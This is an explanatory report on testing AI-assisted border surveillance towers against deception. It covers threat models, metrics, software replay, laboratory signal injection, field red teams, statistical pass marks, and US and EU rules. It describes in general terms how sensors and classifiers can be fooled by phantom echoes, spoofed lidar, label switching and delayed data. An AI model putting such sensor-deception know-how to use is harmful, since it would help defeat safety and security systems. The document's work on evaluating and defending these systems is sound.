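Before deployment, an agency can stage as many crossings and deceptions as it needs, and it knows what the system should report each time. Measuring the error rate in service is slower and requires counting real mistakes, such as friendly drones shot down. A sensible test sequence starts with a written threat model and a measurement of ordinary performance. Evaluators then replay recorded and simulated deceptions through the software and inject forged signals in a shielded laboratory. Next, an independent red team (people hired to act as the adversary) attacks the complete system in the field. After each update, the evaluators repeat part of the sequence. The early stages cost little and expose many faults before the field trials, where every attempt takes people, equipment and part of a night.

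### Writing the threat model

A threat model describes what the adversary wants, knows and can do. Without one, a supplier can call a radar "resistant to spoofing" and no test result can contradict the claim. For a border tower, the threat model should specify whether the adversary wants to create false detections, hide people or exhaust the operators. It should also include what equipment the adversary has, how close it can get and how long it can practise.

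In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that testers can use to describe attacks. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning they affect. For example, evasion means altering an input to a trained classifier, and poisoning means corrupting the training data. The taxonomy does not provide a test for deception or ordinary detection, or set a pass mark. It also covers only machine learning, so it leaves out a forged echo that a radar's ordinary signal processing accepts.

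*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation on a research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, marks eight points where an adversary could attack a system that uses AI. Three involve sensors: the surroundings that supply training data, the sensor itself and the link that carries its readings. The others include the stored data, the model and its live input. The threat model for a surveillance tower should cover every point on such a list or include a reason for leaving it out.

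The attacker's knowledge matters as much as its equipment. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme will compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. A white-box attacker knows the system's inner workings, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. "Hidden-box" presumably means even less access. An agency should test at two or more of these levels, because the difference in results shows how far the system depends on secrecy. If an attack works 5% of the time without inside knowledge and 80% with it, a single leaked manual could make the defence ineffective.

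### What to measure

Evaluators need at least seven measures, each with a clear starting point or denominator:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection probability | Share of staged crossings that raise an alarm, under stated conditions |
| False alarms per day | Alarms with no intruder or hostile drone behind them, divided by days of operation |
| Phantom acceptance | Share of attempted phantoms that raise an alarm |
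| Missed targets under attack | Share of real crossings that raise no alarm during an attack |
| Time to recognise deception | From the start of the attack to a warning that a sensor is unreliable |
| Time to recover | From the end of the attack to normal performance |
| Operator's final decision | Share of cases in which the agent correctly sends or withholds a patrol |

The share of targets a system misses under attack is hard to interpret without the share it misses normally. If a system misses 20% of walkers during an attack and 18% without one, its main problem is its ordinary miss rate. The number of phantom targets a system accepts also depends on where evaluators count them. A phantom may appear in the radar data but fail to become a track and never reach the agent, so the test report should give the count at each of those steps.

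The last measure requires real agents on ordinary shifts. Agents who know that tonight's alarms are staged will look harder than usual, so evaluators should tell them that tests will take place during the season but not when.

### Measuring ordinary performance

The most detailed public method for testing counter-drone sensors is *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), also known as CWA 18150, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). It is a workshop agreement, not an official standard. It came out of COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project in which police forces, research institutes and companies tried the method at sites in Greece, Belgium and Spain. The method covers detecting, tracking and identifying drones, but not shooting them down. Two of its ten standard scenarios are a land border and a maritime border.

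A red team flies drones through the protected area in straight lines, zigzags or circles, at different heights and speeds. Each drone carries a satellite-positioning logger, and the evaluators compare its path with the system's reports. All clocks must agree, because a timing error would look like a tracking error. CEN suggests flying at least 20 targets at once, which also tests how the system handles a crowded sky. Evaluators log the weather, radio traffic and other sources of interference. They also run the system with no drone present to count false alarms.

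The red-team test in CWA 18150 is mainly a test of ordinary detection, in which drones try to get past the sensors by the way they fly. Some tests "may include" spoofing devices that generate fake drones. Because this is optional, a supplier can follow CWA 18150 without being tested against forged signals, and a buyer should ask whether the trial included them.

CEN's false alarm rate also needs changing for border use, because it is the share of all alarms that are false and so depends on how many drones the evaluators fly. A system that raises five false alarms a day has a rate of 10% (5/50) in a trial with 45 correct alarms a day, but 83% (5/6) on a quiet border with one real drone a day. Counting false alarms per day avoids this problem. CEN also times the response from the drone's take-off, so a launch site 2 km farther away adds 100 seconds at 20 m per second, even if the sensor is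 equally quick. Timing from the moment the drone enters the sensor's coverage is fairer.

NATO's counter-drone interoperability exercises, held in the Netherlands since 2021, test whether sensors, command software and countermeasures from different makers can exchange data, using real drones as targets. Public accounts concentrate on connecting products and countering the drones, and do not describe tests with forged sensor readings. A radar's participation is therefore good evidence that it can share its tracks with another company's software, but little evidence that those tracks are accurate when someone is trying to deceive it.

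### Replaying deceptions in software

Once evaluators have recordings of ordinary crossings, they can add false points to a lidar scan, delete a walker or alter a camera image, and run the result through the software thousands of times. ATLAS does this for lidar detectors and SpoofTrackBench for drone trackers. Replaying recordings is the best stage for comparing two software versions, because both receive the same input. Evaluators should keep some recordings secret from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the software to them.

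DARPA's earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), produced tools for testing before deployment. Armory runs chosen attacks against chosen defences repeatably, and APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in real places. GARD mostly tested deliberate deception of machine-learning models running in software, so its tools do not establish whether a complete surveillance tower would resist such deception.

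Recorded sensor data cannot respond to the system being tested. If the tracking software commands the camera to turn left, the replay still contains only what the camera recorded while it was pointing elsewhere. Similarly, if a radar changes frequency when it detects a possible forgery, the recording does not contain what it would have received on the new frequency. A simulation can respond to such commands, but it includes only the effects its designers thought of. Neither method proves that an adversary could transmit the altered signal. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cautions that most demonstrations gave researchers complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings, so they may not reflect how well attacks would work in real operations.

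### Injecting signals in a shielded laboratory

In a shielded laboratory, evaluators can transmit forged signals to real sensors without disturbing aircraft or neighbours. Absorbing material on the walls prevents stray reflections. Electronic delays can make a signal appear to come from a walker 3 km away, even if the room is only 10 m long.

Test signals also need a realistic strength. A transmitter 10 m from the radar delivers 10,000 times as much power as the same transmitter at 1 km, so evaluators working at close range should reduce the power to simulate a distant attacker. They should also send the signal through the antenna. Injecting it by cable is more convenient but bypasses any check on the direction it came from.

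Laboratory tests can show whether a radar rejects a forged sweep or a lidar rejects uncoded pulses, and at what signal strength the protection fails. They can't evaluate defences that compare a reading with the usual terrain, because the laboratory has no hillside or moving grass. They also can't show whether an adversary could hold a beam on the sensor from a real valley.

### Why the whole chain needs testing

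Passing a test of each part does not guarantee that the parts work together. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, in their review of sensor attacks on vehicles, found that only four of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been evaluated against sensor fusion. A high success rate against one detector may therefore overstate the danger. Suppose a phantom fools the radar in 90% of attempts. If 30% of those phantoms survive fusion, 80% of the survivors form a track, and the agent sends a patrol to half of those, the chance of a wasted patrol is

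0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 11%.

To get this figure, evaluators need to measure how often the tracker accepts phantoms that got past fusion. They cannot get it by testing each component on ordinary errors and multiplying the results, because a clever forgery may fool both components.

Testing parts separately can also understate the danger. In a software experiment, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a detector's label for a nearby car from "car" to "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object, and after half a second it discarded the car's track, along with its estimate of the car's motion. The detector drew a box around the vehicle throughout, so a count of missed objects would have recorded no failure. Border software that needs a steady track labelled "person" might likewise never raise an alarm if the label kept switching between "person" and "animal".

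In another of their experiments, delaying the lidar data by one second made the fusion software miss a vehicle only 10 m ahead. Both sensors had measured correctly, but the software combined readings from different moments. Testing either sensor alone would have found nothing wrong, so evaluators should also delay one data stream and check what reaches the agent.

These demonstrations used recorded driving data, and the review also warns against simplified test systems. Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths the paths of objects and may skip motion prediction for an object that barely moves. An attack that relies on a false prediction for a parked car can therefore work on a researcher's assembled components but fail on the complete software. The tower under test should run the same software, settings and alarm rules as the towers the agency will deploy.

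### Field trials with an independent red team

In a field trial, the red team attacks the installed tower from places an adversary could reach, with permission from the radio and aviation authorities. Only this stage combines real terrain, weather, distance and tired agents. But it is slow, covers a few seasons at best, and produces far fewer attempts than replay.

SABER is the closest public model for this testing. It tests deliberate deception of a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone, but not fixed towers. In Bastian's plan, the red team combines physical objects, adversarial examples, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. Each system goes through four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the first sets a baseline. According to DARPA, each event lasts at least seven days, the team must consider several sensors, and the results will include the effect on a human supervisor's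 decisions. DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may learn little about the results.

SABER scores the effectiveness of the red team as

R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the three weights add up to one. A vehicle that averages 20 km/h normally and 10 km/h under attack has P = 0.5. (For the drone, the slides list the failure rate as the measure under attack. This would give a stronger attack a lower score, so they presumably mean the success rate.)

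This score is useful for a programme that wants to improve its red teams, but it would be a poor pass mark for a surveillance tower. With equal weights, a quick attack that barely works (P = 0.9, T = C = 0.1) and a slower one that nearly stops the system (P = 0.1, T = C = 0.5) both score about 2.7. A border agency needs to know which of these attacks it faces, so it should report performance, time and cost separately.

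DARPA also states that it wants SABER to assess vulnerabilities, not work on defences, though the red team will share feedback. An agency buying a surveillance tower therefore has to add a step in which the supplier fixes the faults and the red team tests the tower again.

The red team should not work for the supplier, and its pay should not depend on the result. CEN notes that evaluators report pressure from stakeholders to misrepresent findings more often than any other challenge. The agency can reduce that pressure by fixing the procedure and pass marks in advance and recording every departure from them. SBInet's testers, by contrast, rewrote procedures during the tests.

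### How much a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose the red team attacks 30 times and fails every time. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

For larger numbers of trials, 3 divided by the number of trials is a good approximation.

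| Trials without a successful attack | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One success in 30 attempts raises the upper bound on the adversary's success rate to about 15%. Even a low rate gives a patient adversary a good chance, because someone who succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

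The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is rarely true of 30 attempts on the same night, with the same fog and the same agent. If outcomes on the same night have a correlation of 0.1, then 300 trials over ten nights carry about as much information as

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 77 independent trials,

and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 4%. Ten attempts on each of 30 nights would be better evidence than 30 on each of ten.

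### Including an adversary who adapts

Even 300 independent failed attacks bound the success rate only for the mix of attacks the red team tried, whereas an adversary picks whatever works best. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks, of which one always succeeds and 99 always fail, and the red team picks one at random each time. It has a 74% chance of never picking the successful attack in 30 trials (0.99^30). The resulting upper bound of 9.5% is correct for a randomly chosen attack, which succeeds 1% of the time on average, but an adversary who finds the successful attack will succeed every time.

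A good test therefore gives the red team time to search for weaknesses. The team receives a description of the defences, a copy of the system to practise on and the results of its earlier attempts, and it may change its methods. Several of the image filters that Zheng and colleagues tested looked much weaker against an attacker who knew them. This help also compensates for the team having only weeks to attack a system whose tower may stand for ten years. A supplier may object that it is unrealistically generous to the adversary, which has some force for a smuggler working alone.

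Evaluators should separate the search for the best attack from the final measurement. Suppose the red team tries 20 attacks ten times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 10%. There is a 77% chance that at least one will succeed three or more times by luck and appear to have a success rate of 30% or higher. The team should therefore repeat the best attack from the search in fresh trials and count only those trials towards the result.

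Recording how the success rate grows with effort also helps. If the team's best attack succeeds 5% of the time after one week, 20% after two and 45% after three, the team would probably have found a better attack in a fourth week, so 45% is a lower limit on what an adversary could achieve. A success rate that stops rising is more reassuring, though a different team might still have found another approach. If the team does worse with full knowledge of the system than without it, the evaluators should suspect a fault in the test, because an informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack.

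### Retesting after updates

An update can invalidate earlier test results. New training data may help a classifier recognise drones but also make it accept a phantom that it used to reject. Running the old and new versions on the same recordings is a quick check. If, among 2,000 recorded crossings, the new version misses 12 people whom the old one detected and detects three whom the old one missed, the detection rate has dropped by less than half a percentage point. But a split at least this unfavourable would occur only about 2% of the time if the update had made no real difference.

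The recordings should include every deception that has worked against the system. The agency should also run the laboratory tests after a change to a sensor's own software, and a short field trial after a change to the alarm rules or fusion software. Some software keeps learning the background while in service, so it changes even without an update, and the agency should retest it on a fixed schedule.

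### A test plan for a hypothetical tower

An example tower has a radar that covers 3 km, a camera that checks radar targets and sometimes searches by itself, and a lidar that covers the nearest 200 m. The agency's threat model is a smuggling group that has watched the tower for months, owns the same sensor models and can attack two of the three sensors at once. The group can't open the cabinet or enter the network; a separate cybersecurity test covers those attacks.

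The evaluators start with replay and send any attack that works in more than 10% of runs back to the supplier. In the laboratory, they run each forged-signal attack 59 times, at signal strengths matching a forger 200 m to 3 km away. The radar and lidar go on to field testing only if they never report a phantom without also marking the signal as suspect.

The red team then has three weeks at the site to find its best attack for each aim. It also chooses the routes, and will probably stay more than 200 m away, where the lidar can't help. After that, the trials that count begin:

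| Trial | Amount | Pass | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crossings | 300 | At most 21 raise no alarm | Detection probability above 90% |
| No staged events | 28 days | At most 43 false alarms | Fewer than 2 false alarms a day |
| Best phantom attack | 100 attempts | At most 4 raise an alarm | Phantom acceptance below 10% |
| Same phantom attempts | 100 attempts | At most 1 leads to a patrol | Wasted patrols below 5% |
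| Best hiding attack | 100 crossings | At most 13 raise no alarm | Missed targets below 20% |
| Best flooding attack | 100 crossings | At most 22 lead to no patrol | Agents respond to more than 70% of crossings |

For each of the three attacks, the system must also warn the agent within two minutes of the attack's start and return to normal within five minutes of its end. At most four warnings in 100 and four recoveries in 100 may be late. The tower fails if it misses any of these targets.

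The pass marks are stricter than the limits they support because chance could help a bad system pass. A tower that truly missed 10% of ordinary crossings would average 30 misses in 300, and would have 21 or fewer less than 5% of the time. The stricter marks also mean that some adequate towers fail. A tower that detects 95% of crossings passes about 95% of the time, but one that detects 92%, which also meets the requirement, passes only about 30% of the time. Suppliers therefore need to exceed the requirement by some margin, or the agency has to pay for more trials.

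At 15 ordinary crossings or ten attacks a night, the counted trials take 50 nights. The 28 days without staged events and the red team's search bring the field stage to a little over three months. An agency could shorten it by accepting looser limits, but it should choose them before seeing any results. These figures suit a tower that only alerts agents. A tower that directs a weapon would need much stricter limits on phantoms and mistaken identity.

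A supplier that fails may fix the system and try again, but it must repeat the full set, and the agency should count the attempts. A tower that misses exactly 10% of ordinary crossings has about a 5% chance of passing that trial on one try, and about a 13% chance of passing at least once in three tries without any improvement.

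## What border programmes test and what the law requires

Border agencies have published far less about the equipment they are buying than such a test plan would contain. Most of the public information comes from budget hearings, press releases and audits, and most concerns the United States. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 includes $96.6 million for a network of 890 autonomous towers, 95 of them to be built within the year, according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*. GovConWire's *DHS to Recompete $100M Contract for CBP Integrated Surveillance Towers* divides the 890 into 542 new towers and 348 upgraded ones.

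GAO reports that CBP expects to have 2,300 towers by March 2034, and that the 1,497 additional towers will monitor coasts and waters. Reason's *Homeland Security is spending $1 billion on 'autonomous' border surveillance towers* (2026) places the expansion on the Mexican border, which conflicts with GAO's account. GAO gives the number of existing towers as 803 on one page and 830 on the next. The first figure is probably right, because 803 and 1,497 add up to 2,300.

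### The US "autonomy test"

The 2025 law that pays for much of this expansion bars CBP from spending the money on towers along the northern and southwestern borders unless it has "tested and accepted" them as autonomous. The law requires autonomous detection and tracking to be accurate, but it sets no minimum accuracy and does not mention deception. When it passed, only the weapons company Anduril had qualifying towers, according to The Intercept's *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* (2025).

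By April 2026 more vendors were competing. CBP Commissioner Rodney Scott told Congress that four had passed "the autonomy test" and that a second round would follow in a month or two. He said third-party validators and Border Patrol agents take part in the testing. FedScoop does not report who the validators are, who pays them or whether they can fail a tower against CBP's wishes. Independent validators would be clearly better than a supplier testing its own product, but the public can't yet tell how independent these are.

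The test's criteria do not appear to be public either. *Autonomous surveillance towers certified for U.S. border monitoring by GDIT* (Taylor, 2026) reports that GDIT announced in the same month that CBP had certified its towers. The announcement repeated the legal definition of autonomy but gave no detection probability or false-alarm rate. GDIT vice president Michael Wagner said in FedScoop's *New AI-powered surveillance towers are coming to the southern border* that the towers could detect, track and identify objects up to eight miles (13 km) away in testing scenarios. That range is hard to interpret without knowing what share of people the towers detected at that distance.

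Wagner's accounts of the classifier also differ. He told Government Technology that the software "was trained" to recognise a person with a long rifle or a large backpack. In June he told FedScoop that this was a goal the system would reach over time with help from operators. He may have meant that training had begun but the results were not yet good enough. A published test with people carrying ordinary bags, tools and weapons would show whether the classifier can tell them apart.

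None of these public accounts of the autonomy test mentions deliberate deception. CBP may test for it privately, but a supplier could meet the legal definition using volunteers who walk past the tower without trying to fool it. Scott also did not tell Congress how many vendors had failed or how many attempts each was allowed.

### What GAO found

According to GAO, a November 2021 requirements document sets three key performance parameters for the towers, covering detection, availability and data transmission. The older towers had met all three, but testing for future deployments had not begun. GAO's information mostly dates from September 2025, so this does not contradict Scott's statement in April. It is unclear whether the autonomy test measures the same three parameters.

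None of the three is a limit on false alarms, at least by name. This matters more as the network grows. If each tower raised two false alarms a day, the rate expected of a good perimeter radar, 803 towers would produce about 1,600 a day and 2,300 towers would produce 4,600. At five minutes each, checking the larger number would take

4,600 × 5 / 60 ≈ 383 hours a day,

or about 48 eight-hour shifts. Better classifiers could reduce this, but only a measured false-alarm rate would show by how much.

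CBP is already short of people to do the checking. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) found that the agency had installed more surveillance technology on the northern border since 2019 while its staffing rate for the specialists who monitor it had fallen. The rate was below target, and CBP had no plan to close the gap. Officials blamed low pay, slow background checks and poor career prospects, according to FedScoop's *CBP ramps up surveillance tech without much-needed IT personnel, GAO says*. Auditors also found that some automated sensors were not built for cold weather, a fault that a test in Arizona would not have revealed. Agents could not get data from these sensors while the ground was frozen, which on that border is much of the year.

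CBP expects autonomy to ease the shortage. In a 2022 passage quoted by Defense One, it wrote that autonomous systems should reduce the number of people needed to monitor surveillance. Supporters told Fortune (2026) that the towers keep agents in the field and away from screens. But if fewer people look at the pictures, fewer can notice that a sensor is being deceived, so the software needs stricter testing than it did when operators watched everything.

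Tower alerts may soon send out drones as well as agents. *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026) describes procurement records from November 2026 in which Border Patrol asks companies about drones that would launch from docking stations within five minutes of an alert, and ideally within three. A drone could easily show that an alert was false by looking at the spot from above. But false alerts could tie it up, as they could a tower's camera, and a drone also has to return and recharge. CBP has not decided to buy any drones. It may first invite some companies to give demonstrations, which would be a good opportunity to include false alerts.

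GAO has criticised CBP's measurement of results for years. In 2017 it found that agents did not consistently record which equipment had contributed to an arrest. In 2019 it found that CBP had no measures of how well it secured the northern border between official crossings, and recommended that it develop some. GAO's *Northern Border Security* (2026) reports that by June 2026 CBP had taken some steps but had not fully carried out the recommendations.

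Arrest figures would be a poor substitute for tests even if CBP recorded them perfectly. According to Government Technology, a DHS-funded study found "strong evidence" that one earlier tower programme was reducing apprehensions. People may have walked around the towers, and only staged crossings can show whether a tower detects people or they are avoiding it.

A missed detection can also leave a traveller without help. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) opens with José Morales Bernal, who walked through the desert of southern New Mexico in April 2024 within range of three surveillance towers. His crossing should have set off a series of alerts and responses. Nothing suggests that he was trying to deceive a sensor, so the case counts as an ordinary miss. A tower needs a low rate of ordinary misses before its resistance to deception matters much.

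GAO also found that the combined tower programme has operated since 2022 without an approved baseline, the document that fixes a programme's cost, schedule and performance goals. CBP officials blamed changes in funding and orders from higher authorities to buy particular towers. In October 2025 DHS dissolved the office that oversaw its major purchases, but had re-established at least part of it by May 2026.

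### Exercises in Lithuania and plans in India

Lithuania has been more open about holding tests than about their results. LRT's *Lithuania trials new anti-drone and anti-balloon defences at Pabradė training area* (2026) describes a week-long exercise that the Lithuanian army ran there in February 2026. Lithuanian companies demonstrated equipment for detecting and stopping attack drones and weather balloons. The army wanted to see how well the equipment worked against simulated targets and whether it was compatible with existing military systems. Officials, scientists, representatives of venture capital funds, and guests from Latvia and Estonia attended.

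A larger exercise, Vanguard 26, took place at the Rūdninkai training ground from 1 to 5 June. According to LRT's *Lithuanian military tests systems to detect and destroy drones, balloons* (2026), 15 companies from Lithuania, the United States, France, Britain, Ukraine, Poland and Belgium used their own equipment against targets. The army described both exercises as a way to help officials choose what to buy.

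Using balloons as targets makes these exercises more relevant to Lithuania's problem than a trial with drones alone. But LRT does not report whether any system had to tell a balloon from a drone, or an attack drone from a decoy, and it gives no detection rates or false-alarm counts. The presence of investors and the companies' use of their own equipment suggest that the exercises were partly trade demonstrations. Buyers could still learn from watching a system fail, but outsiders can't tell whether any did.

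In October 2025 the economy ministry offered €1 million for ways to protect airspace from smuggling balloons, and by November it had received 35 applications. The ministry aimed to choose and buy a solution within three months, which leaves little time to test one in more than one season.

India approved two sensor-based pilots on the Jammu border in 2016 and now plans what Financial Express calls a "digital fence" for deserts, mountains, marshes and forests. BK Das of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's military research agency, said AI would help tell civilians and wildlife from real threats and would combine data from different radars and sensors to reduce false alarms. These aims are sensible because many alarms on other borders came from animals and local traffic. However, Das gave no false-alarm rates, and he was mostly describing work still in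 development.

He also said that DRDO was developing algorithms "to decide the IFF" (identification friend or foe). India has already deployed a first generation of counter-drone systems, which detect and identify a drone before jamming or otherwise disabling it. An algorithm that helps identify foes needs to be tested with friendly drones that fail to identify themselves and with objects that resemble hostile drones. DRDO's public account does not mention such tests.

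### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, whose uses are listed in Annex III. Point 7, on migration, asylum and border control, includes AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use in border control for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons", except to check travel documents. A surveillance tower that detects a person on foot therefore appears to qualify even if it does not identify them.

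Whether other border sensors qualify depends on what they detect and who uses them:

| System | High-risk under Annex III, point 7? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tower classifier that detects people | Probably | It detects people for border control |
| Radar classifier that separates drones from birds | Probably not | Neither target is a person |
| RF detector that also locates a drone's operator | Unclear | It finds a person indirectly |
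| Laser barrier with a fixed alarm threshold | No | A simple fixed rule is not an AI system |
| Radar used only by an army for defence | No | The Act excludes it |

A supplier may also claim the Article 6 exception for AI that does not significantly affect decisions, such as software that only prepares material for a human assessment. The claim is weak for a tower if agents look only when it alerts them, because nobody will assess the people it misses.

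Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to exploit weaknesses and alter their output or performance. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and to inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings.

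This language clearly covers a patterned jacket and covers a forged radar echo fairly well. A supplier that sells only the classifier might argue that the weakness is in someone else's radar, so a buyer should make one company responsible for the whole chain. It is less clear whether the language covers decoys. A balloon exploits no flaw in the usual sense, because the sensor measures it correctly, but a system that misidentifies it could still breach the duty to be accurate.

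The Act does not set a minimum score that systems must reach in testing. Article 9 requires suppliers to test their systems against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance, and Article 15 requires them to declare each system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Suppliers of border systems normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves. They could use an independent red team to meet these duties, but the Act does not require one.

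The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. So if an army and a border police force use the same detection software, the police use is still covered. The preamble confirms that the Act applies to military software when someone uses it for law enforcement or public security. Governments may try to widen the exclusion by describing border surveillance as national security. In a 2020 case on data retention, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't avoid EU law simply by invoking national security, but that case did not concern the AI Act, whose exclusion is more explicit.

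These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect a few days earlier, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The Act as first adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. A European agency that wants protection against deception before these duties apply has to write it into the contract.

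### US rules on high-impact AI

The main federal rules come from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* directed agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) quotes the definition: AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The safeguards include pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm and staff training.

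OMB's rules require testing to reflect how the system will perform in real use. An agency without access to the supplier's model must test it another way, such as by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs. The rules do not prescribe tests with forged signals or decoys. One agency could reasonably conclude that real use of a border tower includes smugglers who try to fool it, but another could test only ordinary crossings and still claim to comply. The rules also do not cover national security systems.

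Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and found that some had finished, some had reclassified systems and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. DHS posted an updated inventory of its AI in July. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, credited the department for the update but told FedScoop that the revisions were "puzzling and uneven".

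An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must review waivers every year, and agencies must disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Mondaq lists a further exemption for pilot programmes of limited size and duration. Public reporting does not make clear whether DHS has granted a waiver for its border towers.

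An agency can decide that a system is not high-impact, and FedScoop reported in January 2026 that DHS appeared to make heavy use of this option. DHS had classified 35 of its law-enforcement uses as high-impact for 2025. But The Marshall Project (2026) reports that DHS policy did not treat detection towers as "rights-impacting", the term in the earlier rules, and that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, disagreed.

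DHS can argue that the tower's output is not the principal basis for a decision, because an agent looks at the picture and decides. That is plausible when the agent checks the alert properly. It is less plausible when the software filters out most of what the sensors record, because if it rejects a person as wind or cattle, its output is the only basis for that decision.

### The dispute over secrecy

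Agencies have good reason to withhold some test results. If a report revealed that a classifier misses people who approach from a particular direction, smugglers could exploit the flaw immediately, while repairs can take months. The same flaw may exist in hundreds of other towers from the same supplier. Agencies also have reason to withhold details of the classifier that would make it easier to attack.

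Secrecy is less effective at concealing where the towers are and how many exist. CBP has not disclosed their exact locations or total number, according to Government Technology, yet EFF has counted at least 585 autonomous towers along the Mexican border. GDIT's new model is at least 80 feet (24 m) tall and is hard to hide. Even so, FedScoop found that a tender notice for towers that DHS posted in February 2026 is no longer public.

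Critics object that outsiders cannot check a test whose criteria and results are secret. Dave Maas of EFF told Government Technology that for 25 years he had watched DHS announce programmes with attractive names that auditors later called a waste of money. The record of earlier programmes supports this complaint. His description of the towers as "a theatrical system" goes further than the evidence, because audits have found outages and poor value but have not found that the towers detect nobody. GDIT did not dispute the government reports, and said it had not been under contract to maintain the towers that were out of service in 2024.

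The public found out that SBInet's testers had rewritten their procedures only because GAO had access to the test records. Giving auditors access is more useful than a general promise of transparency, and it doesn't require publishing the records. The AI Act takes a similar approach. Suppliers must register high-risk border systems in a part of the EU database that only the Commission and national authorities can see. When an immigration authority develops its own system, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may read them. Those inspectors will often come from data protection authorities, which know privacy law well but may need to hire staff with radar expertise.

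Cleared evaluators can also publish a summary and keep the details classified. DHS's inspector general did this in 2017 after covert tests of airport checkpoints, in which undercover testers tried to carry prohibited items past the screeners. The public summary reported weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures. It alerted Congress and the public to the problem without revealing how to exploit it, but when a summary gives no numbers, readers cannot tell whether later tests went better.

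A summary for a border tower could include numbers without much risk. Suppose it reported that a red team with a practice copy of the system tried 100 times over 30 nights to create a phantom, and raised an alarm three times. If the attempts were independent, a reader could conclude with 95% confidence that the attack's true success rate was below 8%. A smuggler would learn how often the attack worked but nothing about how to carry it out. The summary should also identify the evaluators, describe in general terms the kinds of deception they tried, and state how many tries the supplier needed to pass.

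A bad result is harder to publish, because a report that hiding works 60% of the time would encourage people to try. Software companies face the same problem, and many researchers give them a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before disclosing it. A border agency might need longer to replace hardware on hundreds of towers. It could brief the relevant committees of Congress at once and publish the summary after the repair or after a year, whichever came first. The one-year limit would prevent an agency that never repaired the fault from keeping the result secret indefinitely.
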